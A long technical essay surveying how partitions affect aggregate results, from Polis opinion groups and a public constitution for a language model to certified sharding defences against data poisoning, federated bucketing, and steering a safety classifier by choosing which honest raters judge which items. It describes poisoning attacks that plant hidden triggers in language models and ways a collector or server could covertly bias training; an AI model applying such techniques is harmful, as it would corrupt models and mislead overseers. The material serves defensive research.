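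Software assigns participants to groups, but several people's decisions affect the result. The developers set limits on the number of groups, so the software looks for at least two even if everyone broadly agrees. The convener, who runs the conversation, writes the opening statements (a median of 23 in the conversations Gelauff studied). The convener can also reject statements, which removes the votes on them from the clustering. Someone who approved many statements on one divisive issue could make that issue the main division between the groups, although participants would still decide how to vote.

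#### Recomputing 112 conversations

Gelauff collected 119 Polis conversations, nearly all with at least 100 participants. For 112 of them, the number of groups could be recomputed from the final votes alone. The number changed in 42 of these 112 conversations (38 percent), rising in 33 and falling in nine.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recomputed from the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
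| 3 | 18% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |

Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are better. Repeated runs from different starting points gave identical groups 97.8 percent of the time, so random starting points do not explain the changes. The published data leave out the intermediate rounds, so Gelauff could not reconstruct the groups that Polis had reported, and an outside auditor would have the same problem.

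The study compares the number of groups, not the consensus scores, so its figure of 38 percent does not show how often a different grouping would have put a different statement first. The comparison also misses cases where two groupings have the same number of groups but different members.

Blair and colleagues looked at the rankings themselves, using surveys in which French voters approved or disapproved of each presidential candidate. In the 2007 survey, 47 percent approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but Polis's method ranked him 11th out of 12. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although she had less support, and her supporters' other votes were more alike than those of Bayrou's supporters.

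The method was also sensitive to missing votes. Blair and colleagues hid some of the survey data and compared the new rankings with those from the full data. Polis's rankings became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes were visible. When the researchers also imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, rankings from very sparse data tended to run opposite to the full-data rankings. In a public collection of Polis conversations, the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5 percent.

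#### Using many splits instead of one

Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants in many ways instead of using a single partition. To score statement X, they use every other statement in turn to divide the participants into those who agree with that statement and those who do not. They calculate how well X does across each division and average the results.

In the 100-person example, Y is the only other statement, so X is tested by dividing people by their votes on Y. X is supported by 57 percent of the 56 people who agree with Y and 64 percent of the other 44. Dividing people by their votes on X instead, Y is supported by 53 percent of those who agree with X and 60 percent of the rest. X scores higher whether the score is the lower of the two rates or their product. Because votes determine the groups, nobody can reverse this result by moving people between them.

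The choice of statements still matters, because ten near-copies of one statement would divide people in almost the same way, and that division would count ten times in the average. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs statements that reflect the population's real disagreements. They suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments, but a person or a language model would have to judge which statements those are.

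### A constitution for a language model

The AI company Anthropic has used Polis to collect public input for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned people's preferences into a "constitution", a written set of principles, and then trained a language model to follow it.

According to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023*, about 1,000 American adults took part. Anthropic aimed for a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, which reduces the need to correct for uneven recruitment. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. Polis found two opinion groups, though consensus was high on most statements. Anthropic analysed the input and wrote a constitution of 75 principles.

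Participants voted on an average of 34 of the 1,127 statements, or about 3 percent. Polis therefore had to sort people into groups from very incomplete information, although it could do so more reliably if the votes were concentrated on a smaller number of approved statements. The exact division would have made little difference for statements that nearly everyone supported. If 95 percent of people agree with a statement and the two groups are equal in size, at least 90 percent of each group must agree with it. The grouping could have affected the ranking of contested statements much more, and those are the ones on which a minority would most need protection.

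## Data shards and buckets of updates

Engineers can also group training data, for example by splitting it into shards. When many computers train one model together, a server may sort their updates into buckets, average each bucket and then combine the averages. Both designs are meant to limit the damage from a few bad contributions.

Corrupting training data is known as poisoning, and a small amount can be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites an attack that planted harmful hidden triggers in language models by poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data. Another attack manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the preference labels.

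### One vote per shard

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence for classifiers that works in three steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, assigns each training example to one of *k* shards. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. A separate model trains on each shard. The order of the examples and the random seed follow fixed rules, so the same shard always produces the same model.
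3. Every model classifies each new case, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the classes settles ties.

An example's shard depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another. It changes one shard, and therefore one model and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leader has *n*₁ votes and a rival has *n*₂, the rival cannot overtake it after *r* additions or removals as long as

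*n*₁ − *n*₂ ≥ 2*r*.

If the rival would win a tie, the gap must be at least 2*r* + 1. Suppose 50 models cast 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other animals, and "cat" wins ties. The gap is 18, so "cat" still wins after any nine additions or removals. A tenth could make "dog" win 22 to 20.

Editing an example counts as a removal and an addition, because the edited version may land in a different shard. The same vote therefore withstands nine planted images but only four edited ones. The number of changes a vote is guaranteed to withstand is called its certificate, and it cannot exceed half the number of shards.

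More shards allow larger certificates, but each model then has fewer examples to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos:

| Training set | Shards | Average accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
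| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. With 1,000 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 photos, and the vote misclassifies more than half of the images.

Sharding lowers accuracy much less if attackers can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and take only the labels from its own shard. With 1,000 shards, this version reached 89.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images survived 392 changed labels.

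#### Attacks larger than the certificate

The guarantee assumes that one planted example can change a model's vote, but real attacks often need several. Wang and Feizi (2023) tested this in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. They added a black square to some training images and changed their labels, so that a model would learn to assign any image with the square to one particular class.

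With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70.3 percent of the time against a single model and 22.5 percent against a vote of 16 models, each trained on its own shard. The vote helped even though 16 shards can never certify more than eight changes, because each shard received only about two poisoned images, often too few for its model to learn what the attacker intended. With 384 poisoned images, the attack succeeded at least 97 percent of the time against both. The defence also lowered accuracy, from 52.5 percent for the single model to 18.3 percent for the vote.

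The best way for an attacker to distribute poisoned examples therefore depends on how many it takes to corrupt one model. If one is enough, each should go in a different shard. If it takes several, spreading them too thinly wastes them, just as a minority wastes votes in groups where it falls short of a majority.

### Outsiders who aim and choosers who search

An outsider who knows the hash function can craft examples that land in particular shards. If the function adds up pixel values, making one pixel slightly brighter moves an image to the next shard. The guarantee already allows for this, because it assumes that every planted example lands in a different shard and changes the prediction of the model trained on it. Even without such crafting, nine examples assigned at random to 50 shards all land in different ones 47 percent of the time.

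Wang and Feizi multiply each pixel value by a random weight before adding the values together. This makes it harder to aim an image at a particular shard, because someone who does not know the weights cannot easily predict where the image will go.

The guarantee does not protect against manipulation by whoever picks the hash function. Levine and Feizi's theorem compares two training sets under the same hash function and number of shards. Someone who controls these settings could leave the data unchanged, try many hash functions or shard counts, and keep one that gives the answer they want on a case that matters. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, since neither Levine and Feizi nor Wang and Feizi test this kind of manipulation.

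The simplest version is the nine-vote example. Suppose nine training examples have four A labels and five B labels, and each model sees three examples and learns only their most common label. A random partition makes A win 21 percent of the time. If a chooser can try ten hash functions that each act like a fresh random partition into threes, at least one makes A win 91 percent of the time. In general, if a random partition gives the desired result with probability *q*, then *t* tries succeed with probability

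1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*.

A hash function still limits the chooser, who can no longer place examples one by one. In the earlier example of 36 supporters among 121 voters, even trying a million hash functions would almost certainly fail to produce a winning arrangement. Searching for a favorable hash function works mainly in close cases, where random partitions already produce the desired answer fairly often.

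Trying each new hash function requires training all the models again. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, one CIFAR-10 model took about a minute and a half to train on a single graphics processor, so 50 shards took about 75 minutes and 20 hash functions would take about a day. That is practical for small models, but much less so for large ones.

Overall accuracy might not reveal a search through different ways of dividing the data. For the version that protects only labels, Levine and Feizi compared two ways of dividing the same images into shards. In nine comparisons, the accuracy of the vote never differed by more than 0.12 percentage points. Some individual predictions could still have become right while others became wrong, but their figures do not show whether this happened.

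A designer can prevent the search by fixing and publishing the hash function and the number of shards before the data arrive. Outsiders could then target particular shards, but the certificate already covers this case. If the designer did not fix these choices in advance, an auditor could retrain with several new hash functions and check whether the answer to a disputed case changes.

### Letting the shards overlap

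*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which obtains larger certificates by using each example to train more than one model. The method splits the data into *kd* small pieces and gives each piece to *d* of *kd* models. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 2, there are 100 pieces and 100 models. Each model is trained on two pieces, which is still one fiftieth of the data, and each example still reaches one fiftieth of the models.

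The improvement comes from knowing which models an example can affect. Suppose a planted example reaches two models, one voting "cat" and the other already voting "dog". An attacker who wants "dog" to win can gain only the first model's vote, which narrows the gap by two votes out of 100. The original method must allow for the gap narrowing by two votes out of 50, twice the share.

More precisely, let *a* be the leading class's share of the votes among the *d* models that an example reaches, and *b* the rival's share. The example can narrow the gap by at most

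(1 + *a* − *b*)/*k*

of all votes. This is never more than 2/*k*, the loss that the original method assumes. For several changes, the certificate adds up the largest such losses. With the same overall vote shares, it is therefore never smaller than before.

Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a given certificate by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. It requires training *d* times as many models. It does not stop a chooser from searching, and it adds two more settings to search over, the value of *d* and the rule for grouping the pieces.

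### Shards for language models

This defence is harder to apply to language models because they write one token at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), the models vote on each token before any of them continues to the next.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and trained one copy on each shard. A vote among the copies chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The certificate guarantees that a choice is hard to change,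 even if the choice is wrong.

Ghitu and Wicker also split human preference data into 20 shards. They used Anthropic's collection of comparisons between helpful and harmless answers to train three kinds of language model:

| Model | First token guaranteed, 1 change | First token guaranteed, 9 changes | Average tokens guaranteed, 1 change | Average tokens guaranteed, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
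| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

Even when all 20 models agree, this method can certify a result against at most nine changes. Adding a run-off to the vote raised the share of first tokens guaranteed to stay the same under nine changes to between 42 and 62 percent.

Ruling out a particular harmful answer is easier than ruling out every change. Suppose 12 models vote for one token and eight for another. An attacker can make the second token win by changing three votes, but needs to change eight to make a third token win outright if it starts with none. Ghitu and Wicker developed an algorithm that calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a particular token win. Their guarantee that an attacker who changed one example could not reproduce a given harmful answer held for an average of 20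 to 25 tokens. With nine changed examples, it held for an average of eight to nine.

They also tested an attack that altered 10 percent of the preference data to inject a topic such as Tesla or immigration into the models' answers. Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons with a single model, in one case from 48.9 to 5.7 percent. The attack was far larger than any of the certificates cover, so this result doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

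The main practical obstacle is the computation needed to run so many models. Choosing a tool took 150 seconds with 500 models on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Sharding the preference data also does not protect against poison in earlier training, because all 20 models start from the same base model.

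Other work on human feedback certifies a single model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies a reward model that learns from ratings of how helpful answers are. This model scores each answer with a weighted sum of its features, so it is much simpler than the language models that Ghitu and Wicker trained.

### Buckets of updates

In federated learning, many computers, called workers, train one model without sharing their data. The workers may belong to different people or organisations. Each worker uses its own data to calculate an update to the model and sends it to a server, which combines the updates and starts the next round. If the server takes a plain average, one worker can ruin the result by sending an enormous update.

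Robust rules such as the median limit this influence, but they can also ignore honest workers whose data are unusual. Suppose about half the workers send +1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, but the median is +1 or −1. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) found that several robust rules fail this way even when every worker is honest. On a version of MNIST where some digits were much rarer than others, the models mostly learned the two or three most common digits.

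In their remedy, the server shuffles the workers at random, averages their updates in buckets of *s*, and applies the robust rule to the bucket averages. Averaging cuts the variance of the rule's inputs by a factor of *s*. But one bad worker can spoil a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested buckets of two on workers with very different data. In one experiment, all the workers were honest. In another, five of 25 workers were bad and copied the updates of one honest worker, which gave that worker's data too much weight. The table shows the accuracy of the trained model:

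| Rule | All honest, no buckets | All honest, buckets of two | One fifth bad, no buckets | One fifth bad, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each number in the update | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Krum (the update closest to its neighbours) | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
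| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The plain average did best here only because the bad workers sent ordinary-looking updates.

#### Four bad workers among twenty

Buckets that are too large can give control to a small minority. Suppose a server has 20 workers, four of them bad, and averages their updates in six buckets of three and one of two. The median of the 20 individual updates would always stay within the range of the honest ones, but the median of the seven averages is the fourth largest. If the bad workers are in four different buckets, they can set four of the seven averages to whatever they like, and so control the median.

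There are 4,845 ways to place the four bad workers. Of these, 15 × 3⁴ = 1,215 put them in four different full buckets, and 20 × 3³ × 2 = 1,080 put one in each of three full buckets and one in the small bucket. A random shuffle gives them control in these 2,295 cases, or 47.4 percent of the time. A hostile chooser who knows which workers are bad can give them control every time.

The server reshuffles in every training round, so the bad workers have a 99.8 percent chance of controlling at least one of the first ten rounds. A dishonest server could get the same chance in a single round, without placing workers by hand, by drawing ten shuffles and keeping the most useful one.

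Buckets of two prevent this, because the four bad workers can then spoil at most four of the ten averages. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, a worst-case guarantee for *n* workers, *f* of them bad, requires buckets no larger than *n*/(2*f*), rounded down. For 20 workers and four bad ones, this limit is two, the same size given by Karimireddy and colleagues' rule.

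#### Steering with honest updates

Whoever assigns workers to buckets may be able to steer the result even if every worker is honest. Suppose nine honest workers each send a single number, four of them +1 and five −1. The plain average is −1/9, so the model's setting should move slightly in the negative direction. If the server puts two +1 workers in each of two buckets of three and none in the third, the bucket averages are 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Their median is +1/3, so the setting moves the wrong way. Any other division into three buckets of three gives a median of −1/3.

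Both results are closer to the average than −1, the median without buckets. Bucketing can therefore reduce the error and still let whoever chooses the buckets decide the direction. The server is well placed to do this because it receives the updates before it groups them. To rule this out, the workers would need to check that the shuffle came from a random seed that the server could not choose or change after seeing the updates.

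### Mixing without random groups

Allouah and colleagues avoid the shuffle. Their nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself. With 20 workers, four of them bad, each update becomes an average of 16. The server then applies a robust rule to all 20 averages. The distances between updates determine which ones are averaged together, so there is no grouping to choose, although someone still has to set *f*.

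The method comes with a guarantee that does not depend on luck. Let κ be a number such that the squared error of a robust rule, compared with the honest average, is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. Mixing first changes this limit to at most

8*f*(κ + 1)/(*n* − *f*).

This helps when few workers are bad. With one bad worker among 20, the limit that Allouah and colleagues prove for the median falls from about 4.5 to 2.3, but with four bad workers among the 20, it rises from 7.1 to 16.2.

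Experiments gave better results than the formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained models on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them bad, whose data differed greatly. They tried five attacks, and these are the accuracies under the most damaging attack for each method:

| Robust rule | Alone | With buckets | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each number | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
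| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |

Buckets made the geometric median's worst result worse, but under three of the five attacks the geometric median was still more accurate with buckets than with mixing. The advantage of mixing is therefore that it avoids very bad results.

Researchers still use bucketing as a baseline. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests it with three robust rules. For language models, *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail when workers fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power. Instead, it trains a classifier to recognise malicious updates so the server can suppress them before combining the rest. The classifier transfers poorly from one base model to another and may become less reliable as training changes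 the updates that honest workers send.

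## Assigning raters to items: steering a model with honest judgments

In human feedback for AI models, a small panel rates each item and each rater sits on several panels, so the panels usually overlap rather than partition the raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, put the usual panel at three to five raters per conversation. The second stage then trains a model on all the panels' averages together instead of counting votes.

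In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, by Liu and colleagues, the collector tries to steer such a model only by choosing which truthful raters judge which items. In the opening example, two raters, Alice and Bob, each have time to judge one chatbot response. One response is about health and the other is about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health responses unsafe and less likely to call political ones unsafe. At first Alice has the political response and Bob has the health response. If they trade, both responses become more likely to be called unsafe, although each rater still judges one response and each response still gets one judgment.

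Suppose Alice flags 60 percent of health responses and 30 percent of political ones, and Bob does the reverse. The first assignment then yields 0.6 unsafe judgments on average, and the second yields 1.2. If Alice instead flags 60 percent of all responses and Bob 30 percent, both assignments yield 0.9 on average. The collector cannot give a strict rater more work, so knowing who is strict in general does not help raise the total.

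The same point holds for any number of raters and items. The collector's prediction of rater *i*'s judgment of item *p* can be written as

*a*_*i* + *b*_*p* + *e*_*ip*,

where *a*_*i* is the rater's general strictness, *b*_*p* is how unsafe the item looks to everyone, and *e*_*ip* is particular to this rater and this item. When workloads and panel sizes are fixed, the first two terms add up to the same total under every assignment. Only the third leaves the collector anything to gain.

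### Choosing panels before anyone judges

The collector in the study does not know the judgments it is about to collect. It has the content of the new items and a record of each rater's judgments of earlier ones, and it works in four steps:

1. It predicts how raters in general would judge each new item, based on past judgments of similar items.
2. It adjusts that prediction for each rater. If *r*_*h* is the gap between the rater's past judgment of item *h* and the general prediction for *h*, and *κ*_*h* is the similarity between *h* and the new item on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjustment is Σ*κ*_*h* *r*_*h* / (1 + Σ*κ*_*h*).
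3. An optimisation program finds the assignment with the highest total of predicted judgments, or the lowest if the collector wants to push scores down. Every rater keeps the same workload and every item the same panel size. Where there are demographic quotas, every panel also keeps the same number of people from each group.
4. The assigned raters' real judgments of each item are averaged, and a model trains on the items and these averages without learning who judged what.

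The 1 in the denominator keeps the adjustment small when there is little evidence. One past judgment of a nearly identical item, 0.4 above the general prediction, raises the new prediction by 0.2. Three such judgments raise it by 0.3.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues drew neutral assignments, which obey the same limits but use random numbers instead of past judgments. They trained models on both kinds of assignment and compared the scores on items outside the training set.

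### How well past judgments predict new ones

Predicting a particular person's judgments is an established research problem. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a contest in which teams predicted how a named annotator would label a text. The winning system, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) present in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gives a language model the annotator's demographic details and as many of their earlier ratings as fit into the prompt. Sorensen and Choi also tested it with parts of this information missing. Lower numbers are better:

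| Task | Full system | Without demographics | With only one earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (error rate) | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Sarcasm (average distance) | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Paraphrase (average distance) | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Logical inference (error rate) | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

On every task, removing the earlier ratings hurt predictions more than removing the demographics. Individual predictions were still unreliable. On irony, always guessing the most frequent label gave an error rate of 0.316, not much worse than the winner's 0.289.

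Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found a similar pattern on larger datasets. Past ratings improved predictions on all four they tested, including DICES. Demographics helped little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a great deal. On DICES, sorting raters into two clusters by their apparent values kept 60 percent of the useful information about them.

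This limits what demographic quotas can do. A rule that every panel must include two women leaves the collector free to choose which two, and past judgments may distinguish raters far better than gender does. Quotas still have some use, since *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that demographics and cultural background help predict safety ratings, even after allowing for differences between individual raters and items.

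Rater-specific patterns become much clearer over many judgments. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to recognise which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. The program was right 57.3 percent of the time with one annotation and 96.4 percent with the average of 50. Telling a hundred people apart would be harder, but a collector does not need to be right about each judgment, because it makes hundreds of assignments and a small advantage in each can add up.

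Choosing annotators by their history can also serve a good purpose. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) select annotators for each item to capture the full range of opinion with fewer judgments. Their method needs a large and diverse pool of annotators, which would also give a collector more ways to steer the model.

### Steering a safety classifier

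Liu and colleagues first tested the method on the chatbot safety ratings in DICES. Aroyo and colleagues had excluded 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 had each judged every conversation, so Liu and colleagues could form any panel from them and look up its ratings.

They divided the 350 conversations in two different ways into 100 for the history, 104 for training and 146 for testing. They also built two designs from the larger part of the dataset, DICES-990, with 144 raters in India and the United States. All four designs used panels of three with fixed gender quotas, and the last two also fixed the number of raters from each country. The collector tried to make the model flag more conversations as unsafe:

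| Design | Training conversations | Judgments per rater | Change in flags, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, first split | 104 | 3 | +63.13 | 48.48 to 76.65 |
| DICES-350, second split | 104 | 3 | +5.02 | 0.05 to 12.70 |
| DICES-990, smaller | 144 | 3 | +8.88 | 5.02 to 13.05 |
| DICES-990, larger | 432 | 9 | +6.11 | −2.58 to 14.06 |

Each change is relative to the average of six neutral assignments. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model adapted to output a safety score.

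The first two designs involve the same people and the same conversations, yet their effects are very different, even though the training data differed much less. In the first split, steering raised the number of unsafe judgments from about 108 to 137 out of 312 (9 percentage points), and in the second from about 98 to 120 (7 points). The model flags a conversation only if its estimated probability of "unsafe" exceeds one half, so a modest rise in all the scores can flip many decisions if the scores lie just below that threshold, but very few if they lie far below it.

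Results in the first split also varied between assignments that nobody had steered. In an initial comparison of two neutral assignments, one produced models that flagged nothing in the test set, while the other produced models that flagged an average of 31 percent. The steered models flagged 72 percent. Two further splits of the same 350 conversations also gave large effects, of 58.79 and 44.52 points. With Mistral-7B, a different language model, the effects in the first two splits were 36.99 and 2.40 points.

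Steering downwards had much less effect on decisions. In the two further splits, it lowered flags by less than two points compared with four neutral assignments, and both intervals included zero. The neutral models in those splits flagged few conversations, so there were few flags to remove.

The evidence is weakest for the larger DICES-990 design. Compared with the first two neutral assignments, steering appeared to lower flags by 5.54 points, the opposite of what the collector wanted. Compared with six other neutral assignments, it appeared to raise them by 6.11 points, and nearly all of the difference between the two estimates came from changing the comparison. Two neutral models disagreed on an average of 13.31 percent of conversations, about twice the estimated effect of steering. The result for the second DICES-350 split is also fragile, because another standard way of calculating its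 interval gives −1.42 to 11.47, which includes zero.

#### The cost in accuracy

Steering made the models worse in different ways. In the first DICES-350 split, the steered models missed only 5 percent of the unsafe conversations but wrongly flagged 66 percent of the safe ones. They ranked conversations by safety about as well as the neutral models did, which suggests that steering mainly raised all the scores together.

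In the DICES-990 designs, the model's ranking itself got worse. The chance that the model scored a randomly chosen unsafe conversation above a randomly chosen safe one fell by 6.0 percentage points in the smaller design and 5.0 in the larger. An organisation with reliable reference labels could notice either kind of damage, but those labels must come from judgments that the collector did not arrange.

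### Steering hazard ratings up and down

The second test used ratings from *Road Hazard Stimuli* (2024), a collection of real road videos for research on how people perceive hazards. All 48 raters had judged how hazardous each of 1,356 video excerpts looked. Liu and colleagues put the ratings on a 0–100 scale and gave the collector everyone's ratings of 288 videos as history. They used another 288 videos for training, with three raters per video and 18 videos per rater. There were no demographic quotas.

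An image model called ConvNeXt then learned to predict the ratings from four frames of each video. Steering upwards raised its predictions on new videos by 3.58 points (95% interval 2.43 to 4.85), and steering downwards lowered them by 3.46 points (2.57 to 4.43). If the model flags every video with a predicted rating above 50, the effects on its decisions are larger:

| | Neutral | Steered up | Steered down |
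|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flags, percentage points | | +12.47 | −9.47 |
| Hazardous videos missed | 66% | 51% | 86% |
| Other videos wrongly flagged | 10% | 21% | 4% |
| Mean squared error | 0.0419 | 0.0485 | 0.0424 |

The errors are for ratings that run from 0 to 1. Guessing the average past rating for every video gives an error of 0.0497, so even the model steered upwards predicts slightly better than a constant guess. Its higher scores help it find more hazards but also cause more false alarms. The model steered downwards raises fewer false alarms but misses most hazards.

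Steering still worked when the panels were doubled to six raters, raising predictions by 3.87 points or lowering them by 2.47. With panels of three, the predictions of a different image model, ResNet50, shifted further, by +5.28 and −3.72 points. But even ResNet50's neutral versions predicted less accurately than the constant guess, so the ConvNeXt results are the better evidence.

### Which parts of the history matter

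An assignment could raise scores by accident, or because the optimisation program favours certain items for an unrelated reason. Liu and colleagues tested for these possibilities by giving the collector misleading histories. The chosen raters still gave their real judgments, so only the choice of panels changed.

In one control, the collector received another rater's complete history in place of each rater's own. On Road, steering with the correct histories gave predictions 4.83 points higher than this control when the collector aimed to raise them, and 4.19 points lower when it aimed to lower them. With swapped histories, the models flagged about 1 percent of conversations in the first DICES-350 split, compared with 72 percent with the correct histories.

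The amount of history mattered too. In the same DICES split, the researchers kept the pool of anonymous past judgments fixed but varied how many of them the collector could link to a particular rater. Linking 100 judgments per rater instead of 10 raised the share of flagged conversations by 48.86 percentage points (25.34 to 70.55). On Road, they measured the gap between the average predictions of the upward- and downward-steered models:

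| Past ratings linked to each rater | Gap in the ratings collected | Gap between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| 64 | 4.06 | 4.91 |
| 288 | 7.41 | 7.04 |

The model reproduced nearly all of the difference in its training targets. But with only 16 past ratings per person, the researchers could not clearly distinguish the effect of a person's own rating history from the effect of someone else's.

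The most informative control left each history with the right person but shuffled the differences between that person's ratings and the general predictions across the videos they had rated. A collector with these records still knows that someone tends to rate high, and by how much their ratings vary, but not which kinds of video they rate higher or lower than predicted. In two such shuffles, the 7.04-point gap between the models fell to −0.89 and +0.42. This agrees with the algebra, in which the useful information, when workloads are fixed, is what each person is unusually strict or lenient about.

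### Rules that restrict the collector

#### Fixing some assignments in advance

An organisation could let the collector choose only some of the rater–item pairs. On Road, Liu and colleagues fixed half of the 864 rater–video pairs by a rule that did not use judgments, and let the collector choose the rest. Every rater still judged 18 videos, and every video still had three raters.

Fixing half the pairs removed about 60 percent of the gap between the upward- and downward-steered models. The gap fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points, a reduction of 4.28 (3.48 to 5.12), and with ResNet50 it fell from 9.00 to 3.47. The fixed pairs take up places on panels and time in raters' schedules, so they also block some of the pairs that the collector would have chosen.

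This measure requires no additional judgments, but it also prevents the organisation from using those assignments for legitimate purposes, such as matching raters to topics they know. Fixing a quarter of the assignments might be enough in some projects. Liu and colleagues calculated how far a collector who knew every judgment in advance could shift the share of unsafe judgments in the first DICES-350 split. Without fixed pairs, the highest and lowest possible shares were almost 100 percentage points apart. The range shrank to 75 points with a quarter of the pairs fixed, 50 with half and 24 with three quarters.

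#### Quotas for content

Another rule sorts the items into groups by content and fixes how many items each rater judges from each group. If health and politics are separate groups, Alice and Bob can no longer trade health items for politics items. A collector can still exploit differences within a group, for example if Alice is strict about vaccines but not about diets.

Any such quota limits the collector's choices, even if the content groups make no sense. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the real content groups with sham groups of the same sizes, made by moving videos between groups. The gap between the steered Road models was 4.99 points with four real groups and 6.54, 7.38 and 6.65 points with three sets of sham groups. The gap with real groups was 1.55 points (0.57 to 2.64) smaller than with the first sham set. When the collector had only shuffled histories, real and sham groups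 made almost no difference, as expected if the quotas work by stopping the collector from using topic-specific opinions.

The same idea failed on the DICES-350 conversations. With two content groups, the steered models' scores were slightly further apart than with sham groups in both splits, but both intervals included zero. In the second split, the flag rates of the upward- and downward-steered models differed by 36 percentage points with content groups, and by 16 and 9 points with the two shams.

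The training data help to explain this. In the second split, the upward assignment collected 52 more unsafe judgments than the downward one with content groups, and 47 or 39 more with the sham groups. Two conversations can have similar wording or subjects and still divide raters differently. A content quota therefore restrains the collector only if the groups reflect how raters disagree, which has to be checked.

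#### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Calibration corrects a model's scores using a separate set of reference judgments. On Road, the researchers used three ratings for each of 192 other videos. They added a constant to each model's scores so that all models had the same average on those videos, which removed the differences in average predictions. But steering upwards still raised the flag rate by 5.63 percentage points and steering downwards lowered it by 3.84, and neither interval included zero. Adding a constant doesn't change how a model ranks the videos, so steered models may still put different ones above the threshold.

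Also stretching or compressing the scores to fit the reference ratings more closely left changes in flags of −1.08 and −1.98 points. Both intervals included zero, but the first ran from −5.32 to 3.89, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Calibration can also hide the effects of steering. In the smaller DICES-990 design, it reduced the effect of steering on flags from 9.60 points to 0.09 compared with the two original neutral assignments, but the calibrated model labeled almost everything safe and missed 99 percent of the unsafe conversations. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a flag to a 20 percent estimated chance of "unsafe", steering changed the total by only −1.25 points, because new flags on some conversations cancelled out lost flags on others. The steered and neutral models still disagreed on 16.3 percent of conversations, which an auditor who compared only the totals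 would miss.

### Which majorities the collector can reach

The experiments measure what a collector can do with imperfect predictions. Liu and colleagues also proved results about what assignment alone could achieve if the collector knew every judgment.

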